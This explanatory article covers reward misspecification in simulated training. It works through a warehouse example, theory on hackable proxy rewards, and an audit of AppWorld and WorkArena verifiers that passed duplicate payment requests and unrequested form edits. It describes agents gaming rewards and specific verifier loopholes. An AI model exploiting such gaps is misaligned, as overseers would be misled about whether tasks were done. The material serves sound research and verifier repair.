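# Reward misspecification in faulty simulators: omitted side effects and task invariants

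## What a simulated task, its reward and its invariants are

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score used to train an artificial agent and the outcome its designer wants. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and shifts towards behaviour that earned higher numbers. Designers often train agents in a simulator because an untrained agent fails many thousands of times, which would be slow and expensive in the real world. The simulator may be hand-written physics, ordinary software, or a world model, which is a learned simulator that predicts the next observation from an action.

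The simulator and the reward stand in for the world during training. Because the simulator determines what can happen and the reward determines which outcomes count, either one can leave out something that matters. A robot that delivers a box may knock over an object in its path, and an office agent that sends the right payment may send it twice. If the reward doesn't account for the damage, training does nothing to correct it, and sometimes the damaging method is faster and so gets a higher reward.

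### States, actions and returns

Such a task is usually modeled mathematically as a Markov decision process. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe one form of this model in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number $r_t$ to each state the agent reaches. In their running example, the agent pushes objects around a small grid, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

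A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, $G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m$. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of algorithms, do this by sampling. The algorithm runs the current policy many times and computes the return of each run. It then adjusts the network to make actions from runs with above-average returns more probable and actions from the other runs less probable, and repeats the process. The designer's intentions affect this loop only through the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking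 it. Without the penalty, nothing in the loop would favour gentle handling.

The builder of a simulator also chooses which facts to include as variables in the state, often without noticing. Everitt and colleagues note that the positions of dirt and obstacles may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, whereas for an agent acting in the wider world it may help to think of the state as that of the entire universe, which no simulator can represent in full.

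### Four ways to fill a shelf

In an invented example, a warehouse agent must move ten items from shelf A to shelf B. The simulator keeps a recorded count for each shelf, starting at 40 items on A, 5 on B, and 12 on a nearby shelf C, whose stock is reserved for another order. The agent can walk, grip, carry and put down. It can also issue a stock correction, the command a clerk would use to fix a miscount. The run ends when B's recorded count has risen by ten. The reward is 1 for reaching that point, minus 0.01 for every step taken.

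The intended way to do the task is to carry ten items from A to B, which takes 20 steps. The agent can instead use the correction command to raise B's count by ten, which takes one step and moves nothing. It can also take ten items from C, which is close by, in 8 steps, or carry the items from A but handle them fast, in 10 steps. Fast handling would break some of the items in a real warehouse, but this simulator has no variable for breakage.

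| Route | Steps | Recorded counts at the end (A, B, C) | Recorded total | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest carrying | 20 | 30, 15, 12 | 57 | Nothing |
| Editing B's count | 1 | 40, 15, 12 | 67 | Ten items exist only in the record |
| Taking from C | 8 | 40, 15, 2 | 57 | The other order has lost its stock |
| Fast handling | 10 | 30, 15, 12 | 57 | Broken items, of which there is no record |

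All four runs receive the reward of 1, but the step penalty gives every shortcut a higher total than honest carrying. Honest carrying and fast handling end with identical counts.

### The intended reward and its proxy

The intended reward is the score the designer would give if they counted everything that matters. The proxy reward is the score that training uses. In the warehouse, the designer cares about the other order and undamaged goods, but the proxy depends only on one number and the time.

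Agents are trained on a proxy reward mostly because nobody can write down the intended one. Preferences over outcomes are complex and hard to specify exactly (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026), so the agent optimises an approximation of them. For large language models, the approximation comes from human annotations, labels produced by other AI systems, or programs that check the output, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A verifier is a program or model that judges whether a run did its task, and its judgement is often used directly as the proxy reward. The warehouse verifier checks whether B's count has risen by ten.

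The same survey defines a proxy reward $\tilde r$ as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order of preference set by the intended reward $r^*$, so that $\tilde r(x) > \tilde r(y)$ although $r^*(x) < r^*(y)$ for some pair of outcomes $x$ and $y$. By this definition, a proxy that differs from the intended reward only in scale is not misspecified. The warehouse proxy is misspecified because it ranks the run that edits a count above the run that moves the goods.

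Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a related property in 2022 for whole policies. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one strictly higher and the true reward ranks it strictly lower. This is a weak condition, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the existence of such a pair does not settle whether the policy that training produces will do well or badly. A misspecified reward makes a bad result possible, but whether training leads to one depends on which behaviours the policy tries and the reward they receive.

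The gap is hard to measure in practice because measuring it requires the intended reward. Toy environments avoid this problem. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a small cleaning task whose designers created the gap on purpose, so that they could measure exactly how a remedy affects it. The warehouse is the same kind of example, and both are limited to faults that somebody had already thought of.

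### What must change and what must stay

A task's designer states some requirements for a run and takes others for granted. A postcondition specifies a requested result that must hold at the end of the run, while a frame condition specifies what must stay unchanged because changing it isn't part of the task.

A reward can miss either the postcondition or the frame condition. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a stacking task in which a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over, which raised that face without stacking anything. The failure involved only the postcondition, which should also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one.

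In the opposite case, a run does everything asked and something else besides. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applies the two terms to software agents and counts extra copies of a requested record as breaches of the frame condition. Sending a correct payment request twice is therefore a breach, even though each request is correct on its own. The AppWorld and WorkArena verifiers both passed some runs of this sort. A false positive is a run that a verifier passes although its outcome is wrong, and all three warehouse shortcuts are examples.

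The rule "nothing else may change" would reject every run if taken literally. The warehouse agent ends in a new position with less battery charge, and software assigns new ids and timestamps to whatever it stores. Abrich excludes such fields when they have no meaning for the task. Checking a frame condition therefore starts with the state difference, the full list of records that changed between start and end, but someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

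A task invariant is a condition that every acceptable run must keep. Frame conditions are one kind, and conservation rules are another. In the warehouse, stock may move between shelves, but the total may change only when goods arrive or leave. This rule lets the counts of A and B change but links the two changes, which the frame condition "leave the rest alone" does not do. The count edit breaks the conservation rule because it leaves a recorded total of 67. Taking stock from C leaves the total at 57 but breaks the frame condition on reserved stock. Both runs also leave A at 40, so a fuller postcondition that checked A's count as well as B's would have rejected them as they stand.

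Some invariants must hold throughout a run. Suppose the agent borrows C's items and returns them before the end. The final counts are correct, but the other order may have come up for packing while the items were missing. A check that compares only the start and end states cannot detect this, however many records it covers.

### The frame problem and the vase

The word "frame" comes from logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, set out a formal language for reasoning about actions and the situations they lead to. One of their exercises was to prove that a person can get into conversation with someone by looking up a number and dialling it. Beyond the obvious premises, the proof needed extra ones stating that a person who has a telephone still has it after opening the directory, and that the other party is still at home.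 They observed that with $n$ actions and $m$ changeable facts, one might need $mn$ such statements, so fifty actions and two hundred facts could require ten thousand.

One solution they suggested was to attach the facts to a "frame", describe each action by the facts it changes, and presume the rest unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, most AI researchers understand the problem as how to represent an action's effects in logic without spelling out a great many obvious non-effects. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) applies the problem to software engineering. Read literally, the specification "B's count rises by ten" is also satisfied by a procedure that deletes shelf C.

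The standard example of an omitted side effect in reinforcement learning comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for knocking it over, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective about one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the others, and that a policy might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at the task. In a footnote, they added that the frame problem seems intuitively related.

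Omitting a fact from a reward is related to omitting it from the description of an action, but the defaults are opposite. Under the convention McCarthy and Hayes proposed, a fact that an action's description omits stays as it was. A fact that a reward omits can take any value without affecting the reward, so omission is hazardous there even though it is convenient in the logic.

Amodei and colleagues distinguished side effects from reward hacking, in which an easy solution formally maximises the objective but perverts its purpose. Taking from C looks like a side effect, and editing the count looks like reward hacking. The distinction is useful for describing behaviour, but when repairing a training setup it is more useful to ask where the information about the damage was lost.

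### Where the gap can lie

In the run that takes from C, the simulator correctly records the damage, a fall in C's count from 12 to 2, but the reward does not depend on that count. The count edit exploits the same kind of gap, since A's count and the total are both available in the state and either would reveal the edit. A designer can close gaps like these by changing only the reward.

The simulator has no variable for goods broken by fast handling, so neither a reward computed from its counts nor a complete state difference can penalise the breakage directly. The designer must either add the variable or limit something the simulator does record, such as gripper speed. Reserved stock lost from C and broken goods on B are both hidden side effects, meaning unrequested changes that the reward does not account for. Only the loss from C would appear in the simulator's records.

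A simulator can also include the right variable but compute it wrongly. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In the warehouse, a fault in the collision code might let the agent carry items through a rack, or might count an item dropped at a shelf's edge on two shelves. A check on total stock would detect the double-counted item. It would not detect the impossible route through the rack, because carrying items that way leaves every count correct.

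The literature often makes fewer distinctions. Krakovna and colleagues separate failures to capture the task in the reward from mistaken assumptions about the domain, which include both missing variables and wrong physics. Dharna and colleagues separate gaming a training signal from breaking the intended constraints of an environment, and say their categories overlap somewhat. Such overlap is hard to avoid. If the simulated warehouse ships a broken item as though it were whole, the error could be classified as a missing variable or a wrong shipping outcome. The count edit could also be classified as wrong physics, on the grounds that a shelf's count should not rise when nothing has moved. But real stock systems do have correction commands, so a simulator that includes one is accurate in that respect.

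None of this requires the agent to interfere with the machinery that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues call such interference reward tampering, and they don't count gaming a reward function as tampering. In their account, the machinery typically consists of the implemented reward function and a way to collect its input, and sometimes also a way for users to update the function. An agent that rewrote the program computing the warehouse reward would be tampering with the reward function. Their other category is tampering with the function's input, which means inappropriately influencing the information the function receives about the state of the environment.

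The count edit is close to that second category, because the reward depends on shelf B only through B's recorded count. Abrich classifies by the channel the agent uses, so anything a run does through the task's normal actions is not tampering. By that criterion the count edit is a gap in the reward, because the correction command is an ordinary part of the job and the reward program runs as written. The classification affects the remedy. Sealing off the reward program stops the agent from rewriting it, but the count edit doesn't change that program and would earn just as much afterwards.

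## How an omission in the reward changes what a policy learns

After the step penalty, carrying items as intended in the warehouse earns a reward of 0.80, fast handling 0.90, taking stock from shelf C 0.92, and editing the count 0.99. The shortcuts earn more only because of this penalty, which the designer added to discourage dawdling.

Suppose that fast handling would break each item with probability 5% in a real warehouse, and that the designer would count each broken item as a loss of 0.5. The expected loss over ten items is 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25, so fast handling is worth 0.65 under the intended reward. That is 0.15 less than honest carrying, although the proxy reward scores it 0.10 higher. If the breakage rate were 2%, the expected loss would equal the 0.10 saved in steps and the omission would do no harm. Below that rate, the designer would prefer fast handling too.

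Removing only the highest-reward shortcut doesn't help much. If the simulator stops accepting stock corrections, taking stock from C earns the most reward. If the reward is then changed to protect C's stock, fast handling earns the most.

### Indifferent, favoured and required violations

A reward is neutral toward a violation when runs that break the invariant earn the same as runs that keep it. It favours the violation when runs that break the invariant earn more, and requires it when only those runs can succeed. A reward can also discourage a violation by accident. For example, an office agent that sends a payment twice takes an extra step, so a step penalty would make it score slightly lower than if it had sent the payment once.

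For a verifier that only passes or fails runs, Youden's index $J$ separates the cases. It is the share of correct answers that the verifier passes minus the share of incorrect ones it passes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use it in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In the theory they review, a policy learns at a rate proportional to $J$ when it is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. The same index works for a single invariant if "correct" means "keeps the invariant". $J$ is then zero for indifference and negative for a favoured violation, reaching −1 when the violation is required and always passes. The warehouse verifier passes all four routes, so its $J$ is zero for every invariant in the example, and the step penalty determines which route the policy learns.

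*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) works out the average effect of training for the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how changes in a network's parameters alter its action probabilities. To a first approximation, each update changes the probability $\pi_a$ of option $a$ by

$$\Delta\pi_a = \alpha\,\pi_a\,(r_a - \bar r),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r_a$ is the option's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. The size of the change therefore depends on how often the policy already takes the option, as well as on its reward.

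Suppose the honest route passes a stack of another customer's cartons. The agent can go round either side in the same number of steps, but going left scuffs the cartons. Both sides earn 0.80, so the average update doesn't change the choice between them, though individual updates can. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), an algorithm that samples one of two actions adjusts the policy in proportion to $(R-\beta)(1-x)$ if it sampled the first action and $-(R-\beta)x$ if it sampled the second. Here $x$ is the probability of the first action, $R$ is the reward received and $\beta$ is a baseline that the algorithm subtracts. When both actions earn the same $R$, these adjustments average to zero. Each one is zero only if the baseline equals $R$ exactly, and it often won't, because returns vary for unrelated reasons such as a slow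 grip.

The probability of scuffing therefore changes at random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, in which a gene becomes common by chance, and finds that the noise's typical size shrinks with the square root of the number of runs the algorithm compares at once. The noise also shrinks as $x$ approaches 0 or 1, so a policy that has drifted into nearly always scuffing the cartons can keep doing so for a long time. Two training runs with the same reward could end with opposite habits, and their reward curves would look the same.

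**When the reward favours the shortcut**, the average update moves the policy toward it. Under the equation above, each update multiplies the odds of the shortcut against honest carrying by about $e^{\alpha d}$, where $d$ is how much more reward the shortcut earns. The table uses $\alpha = 0.01$ and a policy that starts with one violating run for every 99 honest ones. It also includes a required violation, where a simulator fault stops the agent from putting anything down on B, so the honest run times out after 20 steps with a reward of −0.20.

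| Violation | Lead over honest carrying | Updates until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| Scuffing the cartons | 0 | No trend |
| Fast handling | 0.10 | About 4,600 |
| Taking from C | 0.12 | About 3,800 |
| Editing the count | 0.19 | About 2,400 |
| Editing the count when carrying cannot succeed | 1.19 | About 390 |

If violations start at one in a thousand runs instead of one in a hundred, the ordinary count edit is delayed only to about 3,600 updates. Rarity slows the plain policy gradient far more. In the two-action equation from the work on social dilemmas, the average change in a shortcut's probability $x$ is proportional to $x^2(1-x)^2$, and the same tenfold reduction in the starting probability makes the wait roughly nine times as long. Both calculations use averages, but a policy that never issues a stock correction during training gets no information about what one would earn.

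A small lead can be as dangerous as a large one, depending on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is common in training language models, samples several runs of the same task and scores each as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven runs out of eight carry honestly and one handles the goods fast, the fast run gets a score of about 2.65. It would get the same score if its lead were 0.001 instead of 0.10, because $\sigma$ shrinks along with the lead. Gupta and Joshi note that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division.

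When a run can succeed only by committing the violation, training either finds the violation or learns nothing useful. If every run in a GRPO group fails with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Once one run issues a stock correction and succeeds, later updates push the policy towards that correction. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built something close to this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a verifier that passed correct arithmetic answers only if they were not in English. One of their models learned to answer in Chinese.

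How much a rewarded violation harms the rest of the task depends on what comes with it. Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$ as the average true advantage of the runs that contain it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of runs with the pattern, and $A^*$ is the score a run would get from a perfect verifier. A pattern with positive $C$ tends to occur in good runs, and rewarding it even in bad runs mostly stalls progress. A pattern with negative $C$ takes the place of good work, and in the paper's experiments, rewarding a common pattern of this kind made performance collapse. Editing the count has a negative $C$ because an agent that edits it can get the reward without carrying anything.

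### When omitted attributes compete with counted ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how bad the outcome can get when an agent thoroughly optimises a reward that leaves things out. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, each with a minimum value. A person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states are possible, and $C$ rises strictly with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. The agent gets a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those, and it pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value.

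Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, loosening the constraint enough to raise a counted attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

Suppose a robot controls two nonnegative attributes with $x_1 + x_2 = 10$, and the intended utility is $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$. The best split is (5, 5), with a utility of 4.47. If the reward counts only $x_1$, the robot ends at (10, 0), where utility is 3.16. Most of the loss comes late, since utility is still 4.00 at (9, 1). A robot that starts from (2, 8), where utility is 4.24, raises utility until it reaches (5, 5). It leaves the person worse off than at the start only after it passes (8, 2), so someone who checked the results halfway would see nothing wrong.

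The loss in this example is limited because $x_2$ cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Formally, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ must be compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. When utility and constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, one sufficient condition is that the benefit of an attribute relative to the room it uses falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and the room used per unit never becomes negligible.

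The utility $-e^{-x_1} - e^{-x_2}$ has diminishing returns in both $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the two must sum to 10, an even split of (5, 5) gives a utility of about −0.01. If $x_2$ can fall to −10, a robot rewarded only for $x_1$ ends at (20, −10), where the utility is about −22,000. A lower minimum for $x_2$ would make the result even worse. With the utility $x_1 + x_2$, every split gives 10, so omitting $x_2$ from the reward does no harm. The severe result therefore depends on diminishing returns as well as on an incomplete reward.

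Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot could hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. This requirement is another form of the frame condition, and they describe it as hard to enforce when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

### When they don't compete

These proofs depend heavily on the constraint. It fits fast handling, because care takes time and the reward penalizes time. It also fits shelf C, because an item moved to B is no longer on C. It fits the cartons badly, since going round the right-hand side takes no extra steps. Scuffing them frees nothing that the agent could use elsewhere, so the argument that omitted attributes fall to their minimum doesn't apply, leaving only chance drift. The constraint doesn't fit the count edit either, because the edit creates ten recorded items without taking them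 from another shelf. The edit scores higher because it is quick.

Attributes can also improve together. Suppose the robot divides ten units of effort, and each unit spent on $x_1$ also adds half a unit to $x_2$, as when a smoother path both saves time and protects the goods. A robot rewarded only for $x_1$ puts all its effort into $x_1$ and reaches (10, 5). Under the square-root utility, this gives 5.40, the most that any division of the effort can achieve. The reward still omits $x_2$, but the omission no longer causes a loss.

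Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell from a similar starting point. They adapt an economic model in which a worker neglects duties that the employer can't measure. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the attributes, giving a measured attribute the weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ and an unmeasured one only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. Here $r_i$ is the attribute's weight in the evaluation, $w_i$ is its weight in the designer's objective, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation rather than the designer's objective drives behaviour. In the square-root example, with $r_i = 1$ for the measured attribute, $w_i = 1$ for both attributes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent chooses (8, 2) instead of (10, 0), and the utility falls only to 4.24. Wang and Huang prove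 that unmeasured attributes never get more effort than in the ideal allocation, and get strictly less whenever both the ideal and the actual allocation give every attribute some effort.

They acknowledge that an unmeasured attribute may "free-ride" on effort spent on a related measured one, and say that this weakens the distortion without removing it. In the half-unit example, free-riding removes the loss entirely, but their strict result doesn't cover that case because the best allocation puts no effort directly into $x_2$.

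Wang and Huang's argument about software agents is more useful for judging how large an omission is likely to be. An agent with $T$ tools has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tools that might interact, or 45 pairs for ten tools and 4,950 for a hundred. If a fixed share of these pairs creates something new to check, and evaluation effort grows more slowly than $T^2$, the share that the evaluation covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang add that a single overall score can't solve this because it gives only one dimension of feedback. This goes too far, because the intended reward is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would need no other guidance. The number of scores matters less than whether the score changes when a relevant attribute does.

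### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped the assumptions about resources and asked when a proxy can ever mislead. In symbols, two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards (and have nothing to do with Youden's index). If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true one.

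One of their examples is a robot that cleans some of the three rooms in a house. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it does so by at least 1. The kitchen can add at most 1 to the other set's true reward, so the two sets tie at worst. A proxy that rewards only the attic isn't safe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which has a higher true reward.

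The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, half the time, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time. Their proxy returns are 0.5 and 0.4, but their true returns are 0.5 and 1.4, so the policy with the higher proxy return has the lower true return. This can happen because random policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts in how often they clean the rooms the proxy counts, and a difference in the omitted room can outweigh that.

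Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward defines a direction in which return increases. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. When the policies fill a solid region, such a step always leads from some policy to another.

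Restricting attention to policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still fill a solid region. A finite set of policies consists of isolated points, however, so the step that would reverse the ranking may end where the set has no policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set has an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor treats all policies alike. They find it by rotating the true reward until two policies tie, and stopping before their order reverses.

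*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The simplest case that fails this condition is a set of two policies. A proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either as the true reward does or in reverse, with nothing in between. The correction doesn't affect the general conclusion. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any particular proxy is unhackable. The four warehouse routes are a finite set, yet the warehouse proxy is hackable over them because it ranks fast handling above honest carrying.

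### From theorems to a training run

Two rewards can be hackable because of a pair of policies that training may never visit. The definition is also symmetric, so the pair may be a poor policy that training produces and an excellent one that it would never find. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, remarking that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies, and the true reward fell in five cases. The resource model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predicts where optimisation ends, but a training run may stop before that point, while the true utility is still rising.

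Later work has mostly tried to replace the yes-or-no definition with one closer to practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a standard for which proxies are reasonable and a level of true reward below which the outcome counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition of Skalse and colleagues but applies it only to a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the current proxy. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the comparison a designer would make before replacing an old policy with a new one.

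A small error in the reward can also have a large effect. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate goal, and the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there instead of going on to the final goal. In the warehouse, a bonus of 0.05 for every step spent holding an item would have the same effect. The agent would gain 0.04 per step after the step penalty, so 25 steps would match the reward for a delivery, and without a time limit it would never need to put the item down.

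*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from wrong rewards to wrong simulators. It calls a simulator exploitable if some pair of policies ranks one way in the simulator and the other way in reality, and proves that this is unavoidable over any solid region of policies unless the two rankings are identical or one of them is constant. Finite policy sets offer no general escape here. The paper then allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$, so that a reversal counts only if both returns differ by more than $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur if the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return, is at most

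$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, taken over all states and actions. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps, and extending it to 101 steps requires $\delta = 0.0001$. Because $\delta$ is a maximum, it does not reflect how rare the error is. A simulator that is perfect except for one action in one state, where it always predicts the wrong result, has $\delta = 1$ and a safe horizon of two steps with $\varepsilon = 1$.

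## Rewards that check the requested change and miss other changes

The simulator records some hidden side effects, such as the loss of shelf C's reserved stock, but they do not affect the score.

Let $\phi(s)$ be everything the verifier extracts from the final state $s$ before giving a verdict. Two final states with the same $\phi$ get the same verdict, however much they differ elsewhere. In the warehouse, $\phi$ is a single number, B's recorded count. Verifiers for software agents usually extract far more, but a verifier can read the right table and still discard the relevant fact while processing it.

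Abrich looked for such losses in two benchmarks whose verdicts also serve as training rewards. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as a payment service and a music player, which an agent operates through programming calls. WorkArena gives the agent browser tasks on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for workplace records. In a method called mutation testing, Abrich edited the benchmarks' correct reference solutions by hand to omit some work, change a requested value or add something nobody asked for, then replayed each edited solution from a clean start. A separate check examined the resulting state before the benchmark's own verifier graded the run. A pass counted as a confirmed false positive only if the separate check had established the wrong effect, because some edits did no harm.

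### A fourth payment request

In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to the coworkers who have not paid their share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests and passes all four tests. An edited run that repeats the last call also passes all four, even though one coworker receives a duplicate request and a second notification.

The tests check the agent's answer, which tables changed, and whether the run left older requests alone. They also compare the new requests with the shares owed. For that comparison, the test code puts the new requests into a dictionary indexed by receiver, which holds only one entry per receiver. The duplicate and the original therefore become a single entry, and the code finds the three entries it expects. The fourth request is in the data the verifier reads but is no longer in $\phi$.

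Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates, and 39 of the edited runs passed. In 33 of these, AppWorld's internal counters recorded no added write from the repeated call. Those passes remain unconfirmed as false positives because the counters do not compare values. The other 6 were confirmed false positives, covering all three variants of the dinner task and all three of a task that adds songs to a queue. The queue test compares sets of songs, so it ignores repeats. The repeated call added writes in only five of the 16 templates, and the tests for three of those five rejected it.

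The fix adds one assertion to each template. The dinner task now requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money, and the song task requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number. The patched tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors already recommends this kind of check. Abrich also regraded 13 archived agent runs that the original tests had passed, and the patched tests passed every one. One of those runs had started playing music without being asked, which both versions of the tests accept.

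### A flag that vanishes with the page

WorkArena checks for unrequested changes to a form. Its verifier checks the saved values of the requested fields, while a script in the web page watches all the other fields and sets a flag if one of them changes. If the flag is set, the reward is 0. But the flag exists only in the page, so it is lost when submitting the form loads a new one.

In each edited run, Abrich filled in one extra field, submitted the form and called the verifier once. The verifier passed all 36 valid edited runs, which cover 12 fields on two types of form. Abrich had planned 84 pairs of edited and correct runs. In 27 pairs, the comparison was invalid because WorkArena assigns a new serial number to each task, and in 21 the page did not accept input in the extra field. Abrich does not count these 48 pairs for or against the verifier.

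Calling the verifier once, after submission, is realistic for only some agents. BrowserGym, the framework that runs WorkArena, calls the verifier after every step, and one step may contain several actions. The verifier therefore runs only once for an agent that fills the field and submits the form in one step. For an agent that fills one field per step, the result depended on the type of field and when the agent filled it.

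| Extra field | When filled | Runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | 0 |
| Drop-down | Last | 4 | 0 |
| Text, or link to another record | Last | 8 | 1 |

The likely cause is timing. A browser reports a change to a drop-down immediately, but reports a change to a text box only when the cursor leaves the box. If the text box comes last, the cursor leaves it on the click that submits the form, and the flag then disappears with the page. Just before submission, the flag was set in all four drop-down runs and in none of the other eight, which fits this explanation. The flag is not always lost, however, as it was still set after submission in two runs on one field. A patched verifier that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

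The reward depends on the order in which the fields are filled, even though the damage is the same in any order. This reward would not discourage a policy from sometimes filling in extra text fields, as long as it filled them last.

Both verifiers were much better at checking the requested work. Of 261 graded runs with a planted omission or wrong value, they rejected 252. In the other 9, the planted error was harmless because the form's default value happened to be the requested one. They also rejected all 118 runs that correctly did a task differing from the requested one in a single parameter, such as an amount or a recipient.

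This contrast is partly due to the method. Abrich wrote every edit after reading the verifiers' source code, so the audit shows that particular gaps exist but not how common they are. In AppWorld, the only unrequested change Abrich tried was repeating the last call. Abrich also has a commercial interest in such findings, having founded the company behind OpenAdapt, which makes software for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect. The code and evidence are public. Abrich withdrew nine runs from an earlier version of the WorkArena results after finding that a defect in the audit's software had invalidated them.

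Abrich cites some supporting evidence from a study by S. Sun, which altered saved final states in three benchmarks. The official evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the task in the ToolSandbox benchmark.

### What training would do with the duplicate

The CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit papers each report training on 90 AppWorld tasks, which is the size of the released training split that contains the three dinner tasks. CANOPY gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, and Entropy-Preserving RL gives the fraction of tests passed. ProCredit adds a bonus to the all-tests reward for progress on tests that failed at the start. All three rewards depend only on the test verdicts, so the duplicate run and the correct run, which have the same verdicts, earn the same maximum reward. Abrich derived this from the published formulas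 without training a policy.

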